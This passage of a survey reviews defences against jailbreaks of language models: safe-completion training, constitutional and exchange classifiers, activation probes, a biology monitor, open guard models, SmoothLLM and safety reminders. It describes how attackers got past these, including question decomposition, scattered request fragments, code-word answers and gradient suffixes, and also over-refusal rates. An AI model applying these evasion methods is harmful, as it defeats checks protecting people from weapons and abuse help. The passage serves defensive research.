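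| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Comparisons in which this model was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The number of answers that reviewers called plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. These ratings are a useful check because the training reward and the main safety test both used a model to apply OpenAI's policy, and a model can learn to exploit such a grader. But OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record in knowledge work, and they may not have known which details in a chemistry or hacking answer would help a criminal.

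### Whether it holds when users adapt

The experiments mainly show that safe-completion training improves how models handle ambiguous requests. They don't test strategic users, because the prompts came from ordinary traffic. Some of the people who wrote them surely meant harm, but none was revising an attack in response to the new model's answers.

Safe-completion training might also help against attackers, because training that targets harmful answers shouldn't need to anticipate each disguised request. Zou and colleagues gave the same reason for circuit breakers, but adaptive attacks defeated that defense. The reward models in safe-completion training also score answers only while the model is learning. After release, the model has to infer from the prompt what it may write, so a sufficiently unfamiliar prompt can still lead it to write something that the reward models would have marked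 down.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests with known jailbreaks. GPT-5's faster model, which answers most questions in ChatGPT, also had safe-completion training. On prompts about non-violent crime, it gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, against 93.7% for GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The new training produced no visible improvement in the faster model's resistance to known jailbreaks. GPT-5 Thinking scored 99.5% and o3 98.5%. On a separate set of difficult conversations, the faster model did significantly better than GPT-4o on illicit requests but significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual outputs and described them as low-severity violations.

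Attackers who could adapt their methods soon had more success. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, several groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 after its release. These reports show that jailbreaks existed, but not how much effort they took or whether o3 would have been easier to break.

### Adding up permitted answers

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if several permitted answers together contain enough information to cause harm. The reward and the test of meaningful facilitation both apply to one answer at a time, so twenty answers could each stay below the threshold while their combined content is well above it.

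Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, give a way to measure this. Suppose an adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question, and let $p$ be the probability they assign to the correct answer beforehand and $p'$ the probability after reading the model's replies. The leakage is

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

With four options and no prior knowledge, $p$ is 0.25. If one reply raises it to 0.35, the leakage is about 0.12 (using natural logarithms). If a series of replies raises it to 0.9, the leakage is 1.15, even if no single reply revealed much.

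Glukhov and colleagues then ask what follows if a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any one reply to $\varepsilon$. For $k$ separate questions, they prove that

$$I_k \le k\varepsilon + \Delta_k,$$

where $I_k$ is the expected total leakage and $\Delta_k$ accounts for dependence between the replies. Even when $\Delta_k$ is zero, the guaranteed limit grows with every question. Replies may overlap, so the true total can be much lower, but a limit on single answers doesn't guarantee it.

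A company could divide a fixed allowance equally among $k$ questions, giving each answer $1/k$ of the total. But it would have to know how many questions an adversary will ask, and the answers would become less useful to everyone. Glukhov and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for a safeguard that withholds replies at random. If the safeguard lets through one reply in five, a legitimate user gets a fifth of the usefulness.

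In a 2024 experiment, a program that asked only innocuous-looking questions gained more knowledge on a set of hazardous biology questions than a standard jailbreaking program did. The test was multiple-choice, so it measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry anything out. The experiment also predates safe-completion training, which could make this kind of attack harder, because it withholds operational detail, or easier, because it replaces refusals, which reveal almost nothing, with partial answers.

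### Independent tests

The first prominent outside test was unfavourable. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse to GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The group judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). It found that GPT-5 often placed a warning beside the risky content. The group concluded that safe completion prevents unsafe output less well than refusal did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025).

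The numbers don't support such a general conclusion. If the two models were equally safe and their answers independent, a gap of 11 or more would still arise about 15% of the time. The models also differ in many ways besides their safety training. The complaint about warnings is harder to dismiss, because this method allows an answer to include a dangerous detail alongside a warning, which a bare refusal can't do.

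The group also found that GPT-5 encouraged users to continue in 99% of the conversations, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Safe-completion training may have contributed, because it rewards useful alternatives, and GPT-5's answer about fireworks ended with offers of further help. Whether this is harmful depends on what the model offers, since suggesting ways to find a counsellor is very different from offering a stricter diet plan.

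Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a more systematic test in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and added four paraphrases of every dual-use prompt. Twenty models answered them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The main score for usefulness is helpfulness multiplied by safety, as in OpenAI's reward, except that safety is either 0 or 1, so even a slightly unsafe answer scores zero.

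GPT-5.4 scored highest for usefulness, at 0.56 against an average of 0.42, but its average safety was comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024. GPT-5.4 did better than Llama when Uppaal and colleagues counted only the tasks on which a model was safe in all three versions, so its behaviour was more consistent.

Rewording a request still often changed whether the answer was safe. Across the twenty models, 53% of the sets of dual-use paraphrases received only safe answers, 21% received only unsafe ones, and 25% received both. For the sets that received both, a user who got a safe answer could have gotten an unsafe one by rewording the request, much as with o3 and the pyrotechnics. The models had different kinds of safety training, so these averages don't measure safe-completion training in particular.

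Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. High-level answers on the original subject were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe only 19% of the time. Leaving out the steps evidently isn't enough, since an attacker can learn where to look from an explanation of why something fails. The comparison doesn't prove that reframing causes the improvement, because models may give vague answers to the riskiest requests and reframe the easier ones.

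OpenAI's definition of a safe completion includes high-level guidance, the type of reply that did badly here. GPT-5's reply about fireworks was closer to the reframed type. Rewarding helpful alternatives could encourage more such replies, but the product $h \cdot s$ gives them the same reward as a general answer with the same scores.

When a model had given an unsafe answer, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the prompt again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a restricted answer or a refusal. In those cases it had recognised the risk but hadn't kept to the limit while writing, so better recognition of intent wouldn't fix this failure.

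The grading deserves some caution. On dual-use answers, the automatic harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while individual human raters differed from the average of the other raters by 0.56. The benchmark's definition of unsafe also differs from OpenAI's, and some of the general answers that score poorly on it would probably pass OpenAI's test of meaningful facilitation.

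### Where intent returns

Like OpenAI, Anthropic moved away from bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues note that in February 2025 it had reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that both followed the policy and were more helpful. Anthropic used preferences between answers, without an explicit product of two scores. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative method that adjusts a model's activations while it writes. It keeps the existing boundary between complying and refusing, and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

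Judging the answer becomes harder when a model acts as an agent, because the harm may come from its actions. Withholding harmful text prevents the harm it would cause, but an agent with access to a company's files may need permission to change one folder and no others. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal can't express such a limit because it blocks an action entirely. By September 2026 OpenAI was evaluating agents' actions as well as their text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure, defined as the share of cases in which neither the response nor the actions are disallowed. A bare refusal passes that test, so the rate doesn't measure helpfulness, which OpenAI reports separately.

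Cybersecurity shows the main drawback of ignoring who is asking. A hospital's security team and the gang attacking it may need the same explanation of the same flaw, and a model that judges only the answer must give it to both or to neither. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) argues for using more of the conversation to judge what the user is trying to do. It also found that telling a model the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals as one would expect. It may be reasonable for models to discount such statements, since an attacker can type them too.

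OpenAI now bases part of the decision on the account. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers, as with o3, but the difference now depends on evidence about the user that rewording a single prompt doesn't change. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new robustness training for this gain, which suggests that safe-completion training had not been enough against deliberate attacks.

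## Classifiers that watch the conversation

In all the training methods described so far, the model under attack determines what it may write. A guard classifier gives part of that job to a second model, so an attacker has to get a harmful answer out of one model and past another. A company can also retrain the classifier without changing the model it protects. But the classifier has to process ordinary users' conversations too, which takes computing power, and it will block some legitimate ones.

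### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to let through. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The harmless categories matter because a classifier whose only chemistry examples were about weapons might learn to block the whole subject.

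Language models then write most of the training data. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software removes accidental refusals and produces variants of the rest by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds harmless material from other sources to limit false refusals. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate fresh data.

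The system has two classifiers, both of them fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the protected model is writing it and can stop it at any token, so users don't have to wait for a check of the finished text. This means that it must judge incomplete answers. Let $t_{1:T}$ be an answer of $T$ tokens, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

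$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big).$$

The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,p)=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$ is small when the estimate $p$ is close to the label $y$. Summing it over positions trains the classifier to predict the final label from every prefix of the answer. The usual next-token prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the classifier from drifting too far from ordinary language modelling.

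The system can't undo a block, so one high score matters more than many low ones. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the score at each position with the highest score up to that point.

### A robust prototype and a usable successor

Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a prototype, but the paper's figures for refusals and computing overhead come from a later system. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. The jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

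None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. The participants knew how the system was built, and most could revise an attack after learning which answers had passed. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grader, either by making the questions more innocuous or by obtaining very long answers that scored points through their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

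This prototype shows that classifiers can withstand a lot of skilled effort to break them, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is more than any company could impose on its users.

For the later system, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. Compared with the unguarded model, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, notes that it was not statistically significant. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons fell from 86% to 4.4%. The paper reports only automated attacks on this version.

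Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025, with eight questions for participants to get past. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real deployment it could have repaired them.

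### Judging the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in the design itself. Some attackers got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through a longer, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer with code words or metaphors. The output classifier had no access to the prompt, so it couldn't determine what the code words stood for.

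Such attacks make the model less capable, as jailbreaks often do. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Under two attacks of this kind it scored 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. Because the two attacks reduced the score by different amounts, Cunningham and colleagues worry that someone could find another that does less damage to the answers.

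Anthropic's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It first judges the prompt, then reassesses the conversation as each batch of new tokens arrives. The company didn't need to train it specially, because the company's existing input classifier worked well when shown both the prompt and the answer. The exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers, mainly because a larger model now reads the answers.

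Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers found 13 in the older design and two in the exchange classifier, though they made about three times as many attempts on the older one. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the finders' own estimates. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also answered all eight, making it a universal jailbreak by this standard, and took 100 hours.

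### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cascade reduces the cost by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the smaller one costs $c$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$C=c+f.$$

In Anthropic's cascade, $c$ was about 1/3 and $f$ about 0.1, giving a total of 0.43 units, 77% of it from the first stage. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from other improvements, including a newer second-stage model that alone cut compute by a factor of three.

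The first stage can flag a lot of harmless conversations, because a false alarm there leads only to another check. Its misses are more serious, since the larger classifier never sees those exchanges. The probability of catching an attack is

$$\Pr(\text{caught})=\Pr(\text{stage 1 flags})\times\Pr(\text{stage 2 flags}\mid\text{stage 1 flags}),$$

so an attacker only needs to get past one of the two. Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red teaming, but this doesn't guarantee that it will flag new kinds.

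In the bounty programme, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade, but none got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort. When participants in a bounty find no universal jailbreak, the result may therefore depend as much on their time and tools as on the system.

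### A probe inside the model

Anthropic's final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Zhao and colleagues had also found that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, which gave some reason to expect a probe to catch jailbreaks.

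At each token $t$ of the exchange, the probe joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long list $\psi_t$ and computes

$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t).$$

$W$ holds one learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The result $z_t$, called a logit, is positive when the probe rates "harmful" as more likely and negative when it rates "harmless" as more likely. The function $\sigma$ converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and a logit of 3 becomes 95%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

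Scores for single tokens are noisy, so in training the probe averages the last $M=16$ of them:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}.$$

If one of sixteen tokens has a logit of 8 and the rest have −4, the average is −3.25, which is too low to trigger a flag. A sustained run of high scores still triggers one. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

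A harder problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may open with the same chemistry question. If every position counted equally in training, and half of the exchanges with that opening were harmful, the probe would learn to give the question a 50% probability of harm, even though the question itself is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a softmax-weighted loss:

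$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}.$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe scores harm highest. The setting $\tau$ controls how concentrated they are, and Anthropic used $\tau=1$. If the average logit is −4 during the opening of a harmful exchange and 2 once the dangerous part begins, a position in the dangerous part counts about 400 times ($e^{6}$) as much as one in the opening. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the loss on the worst false alarm, which suits a system where a single flag ends the answer.

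Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe performed worse when they removed either the averaging or the weighting, or had it read fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

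Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose how much weight to give each one using the same data on which they reported the result, which can overstate the benefit, but equal weights did almost as well.

The attackers behind those 7,000 exchanges weren't trying to fool this probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That seems plausible for Claude, whose activations users can't see, but Arditi and colleagues' suffix shows that a prompt can change an open model's activations in a targeted way. Red teaming of the finished system is better evidence.

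In that system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku-based exchange classifier. The score for those exchanges is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6, so a confident classifier can outweigh the probe. If the classifier gives only −2, the final score stays positive, at 0.75.

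### How far the counts separate the systems

The table compares all four systems. Compute is relative to the older design, and the last column gives 95% intervals calculated from the number of vulnerabilities found.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
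| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The intervals treat discoveries as independent events that occur at a constant rate. If a test should turn up $\mu$ vulnerabilities on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly $k$ as

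$$\Pr(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The interval contains every $\mu$ for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low, with a 2.5% cut-off on each side. For a single discovery, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing both ends by 0.198 million queries gives the range in the last row.

All four intervals overlap. Cunningham and colleagues say the final system was the most robust, and it has the lowest measured rate. But if it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, it would still have had one or none of the two systems' 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading both sides of the conversation is somewhat stronger. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and an advantage at least that large over the oldest design would arise by chance in about 4% to 5% of cases. We can't tell from the counts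 which of the three is best.

The uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because one person may discover several related attacks. The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half the questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attackers more effective, so the newer systems may be better than their counts indicate.

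Discovery times don't settle the ranking either. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it. Its 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real traffic and includes any harmful requests, so it isn't a false refusal rate.

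The evidence on cost is much clearer. The final system needs about a twenty-ninth as much computing as the older classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so a company can afford to check every conversation.

### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks the topic instead of looking for signs of an attack. In GPT-5's reasoning versions, a fast classifier checked whether each conversation concerned biology. If it did, a reasoning model compared the response with a list of biological threats to determine whether the user could see the response. The system checked user messages and calls to outside tools as well as final answers. A topic filter should be hard to fool with a false but plausible purpose, since a question from someone claiming to be a vaccine researcher is still about biology. It may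 be easier to fool by disguising the subject.

For each stage, OpenAI reports recall (the share of relevant cases that the classifier flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. About a third of its flags were wrong, which OpenAI accepted to catch more dangerous answers. Because the cases were so difficult, these figures don't give the error rates on ordinary traffic.

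OpenAI also hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and says the monitor would have blocked all three. In a separate campaign on the contest platform Gray Swan, OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. Checking the monitor against finished attacks doesn't show whether the same people could have adapted them to get past it.

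The UK AI Security Institute had more access, including to details of the monitor's design and its chains of thought, and found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI said it was fixing the vulnerability and that developing such an attack would normally have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found a possible way past the monitors in 80 hours of testing, but the resulting answers were much worse.

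OpenAI has since added classifiers that read activations. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they can interrupt an unsafe answer while the Sol and Terra models are writing it. OpenAI says they also cover cyber abuse. The card reports an early recall of 93.5% on important prompts from red-teamers who attempted tasks modelled on new biological and chemical threats. That figure is for OpenAI's safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the activation classifiers contribute.

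### Open guard models and new attacks

Developers who can't build such a system can download a guard model. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares its model with several of the main ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and processes images as well as text, while its Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million and detects only jailbreaks and planted instructions. Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classify both prompts and responses, and Qwen3Guard covers many languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes, reasons from a written policy that the developer supplies, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the model.

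Independent testing suggests that public benchmark scores poorly predict how well guard models handle unfamiliar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

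Young's comparison exaggerates the drop for some models, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only ten of the new ones were. A model that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public set for that reason alone. Llama Guard 3 8B's score, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was about equally weak on both. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives about 90% and between 29% and 36%, so it did catch a much smaller share of the harmful new prompts.

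The cause could be that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public prompts, or that the new ones were more subtle. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to work, and 145 is a small sample. In the same test, Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 13.6% of cases, sometimes producing the harmful content it was supposed to detect.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested guard models on threats that had got past a guard made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company, between April and June 2026. Three were new jailbreak techniques and three were kinds of harm that Sangfor's guard had not trained on. The table averages the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

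$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

| Guard model | New jailbreak techniques | New kinds of harm | Six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 46.6 | 85.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.6 | 61.2 | 88.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60.0 | 32.1 | 73.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39.8 | 24.2 | 70.2 |
| Sangfor's guard before retraining | 71.6 | 45.0 | 85.3 |
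| Sangfor's guard after six rounds | 97.0 | 98.8 | 86.8 |

Qwen3Guard did about as well on the new jailbreak techniques as on general benchmarks, and much worse on the new kinds of harm. Some of those failures come from differences in policy. One of the new categories was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Sangfor's customers wanted it blocked, but an American company has little reason to make its guard flag it. Llama Guard scored below 1 in that category. Language also matters, since much of the test was in Chinese, and Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are built mainly for English.

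Some of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, and the company's guard was trained on data written for exactly these threats, so its lead over the other models isn't surprising. The speed of retraining is more informative. Using training data written by language models, the company could retrain its guard against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of staff time. Over two months, this process handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a little-used language because the models writing the training data were weak in that language too.

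Retraining of this kind also works against automated attackers, at least on fixed tests. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that kept adding new techniques and got past the existing guard YuFeng-XGuard almost every time. They then trained a guard repeatedly on the attacker's latest output, and it caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how well the finished guard would perform against the next attacker, which will adapt to it.

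## Defences that change how the model reads, reasons or writes

Guard classifiers screen a conversation from outside the protected model. Developers can also change how the model itself processes the conversation, by altering the prompt before the model reads it, giving the model more time to reason, or adjusting which tokens it chooses as it writes. Many of these defences need no retraining, and the simplest add only a few sentences to the prompt.

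### Filtering and rewriting the prompt

A perplexity filter looks for text that people would hardly ever write. A language model scores the prompt's $n$ tokens, and the filter computes

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, exceeds a threshold. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Attack suffixes found by gradient search often look like gibberish and score far higher. According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025), the filters readily catch them but do less well against other attacks. Fang and colleagues found that when a language model had reworded the request in fluent prose, 70% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded with or without the filter. The filter also needs an extra pass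 through a model, which took about 0.9 seconds on the long prompts tested in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026).

Paraphrasing defences use a model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the protected model, which is meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested this with 20 attack prompts per model. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B, a difference of two prompts that may be due to chance. The extra model call raised the average time per query on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. The operator may also have to defend the rewriting model, since it receives the attack first.

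### A vote over altered copies

Attack suffixes found by gradient search often stop working when a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defence on this weakness. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority group.

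Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy produces no harmful answer. If the copies are independent and a tie counts as safe, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, a majority vote over five altered copies stops the attack 94% of the time, and over eleven, 99%. If the attack survives most alterations, so that $\alpha=0.4$, five copies stop it 32% of the time and eleven only 25%. The vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so extra copies help the attacker when $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

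The paper's guarantee assumes $k$-instability, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is about 0.98 if $k=6$.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and one fitted curve for Llama 2 still gave a rate of about 10% after ten changes. The paper's guarantee therefore allows the attack to succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$ even after $k$ changes. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the example gives $\alpha\ge 0.98\times0.95\approx0.93$, and most of the three copies are safe about 98.6% of the time. This weaker guarantee still covers only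 suffix attacks by someone who doesn't adapt to the defence.

In the 2023 tests, the gradient search had succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and on about half of those to Llama 2. The defence cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at random. With two copies, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1%. The defence only halved attack success on Vicuna and GPT-4 when a language model had reworded the requests, presumably because fluent text keeps its meaning when a few characters change.

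Each query requires $N$ runs of the model, and the noise makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the character changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, to limit this damage.

### Safety reminders and their price

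A safety reminder is an instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. It is placed in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, and its only overhead is the tokens it adds. In Niloy and Rahaman's comparison, it did best overall, cutting attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1. A list of forbidden patterns cut the rates to 35% and 25%, respectively. A filter described as measuring perplexity, but which in fact scored odd characters and encodings, did not change either rate.

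This comparison is weak evidence. Niloy and Rahaman ran their attacks on seven models but tested the defences on only two, and they scored the defences with a judge they describe as defective. In the main test, at least 80 of the judge's 472 "successes" were refusals that it missed because they contained curly apostrophes. Nguyen and colleagues found that judges of this kind can be badly wrong on translated requests. Niloy and Rahaman also didn't measure the reminder's effect on harmless requests. The other defences blocked none of ten harmless prompts, which is compatible with an underlying false refusal rate of up to about 26%.

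*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives better evidence on the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. On a Qwen model, for each percentage point of added false refusals, attack success fell by 11.7 points with a safety reminder, 6.3 points with spotlighting (marking untrusted text) and 2.9 points with a layered defence. False refusals were measured on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so one point is only two or three prompts and the ratio for the safety reminder is imprecise. The layered defence raised false refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama it also cut attack success by 36 points, to 11.7%, which is only about two points for each point of added false refusals.

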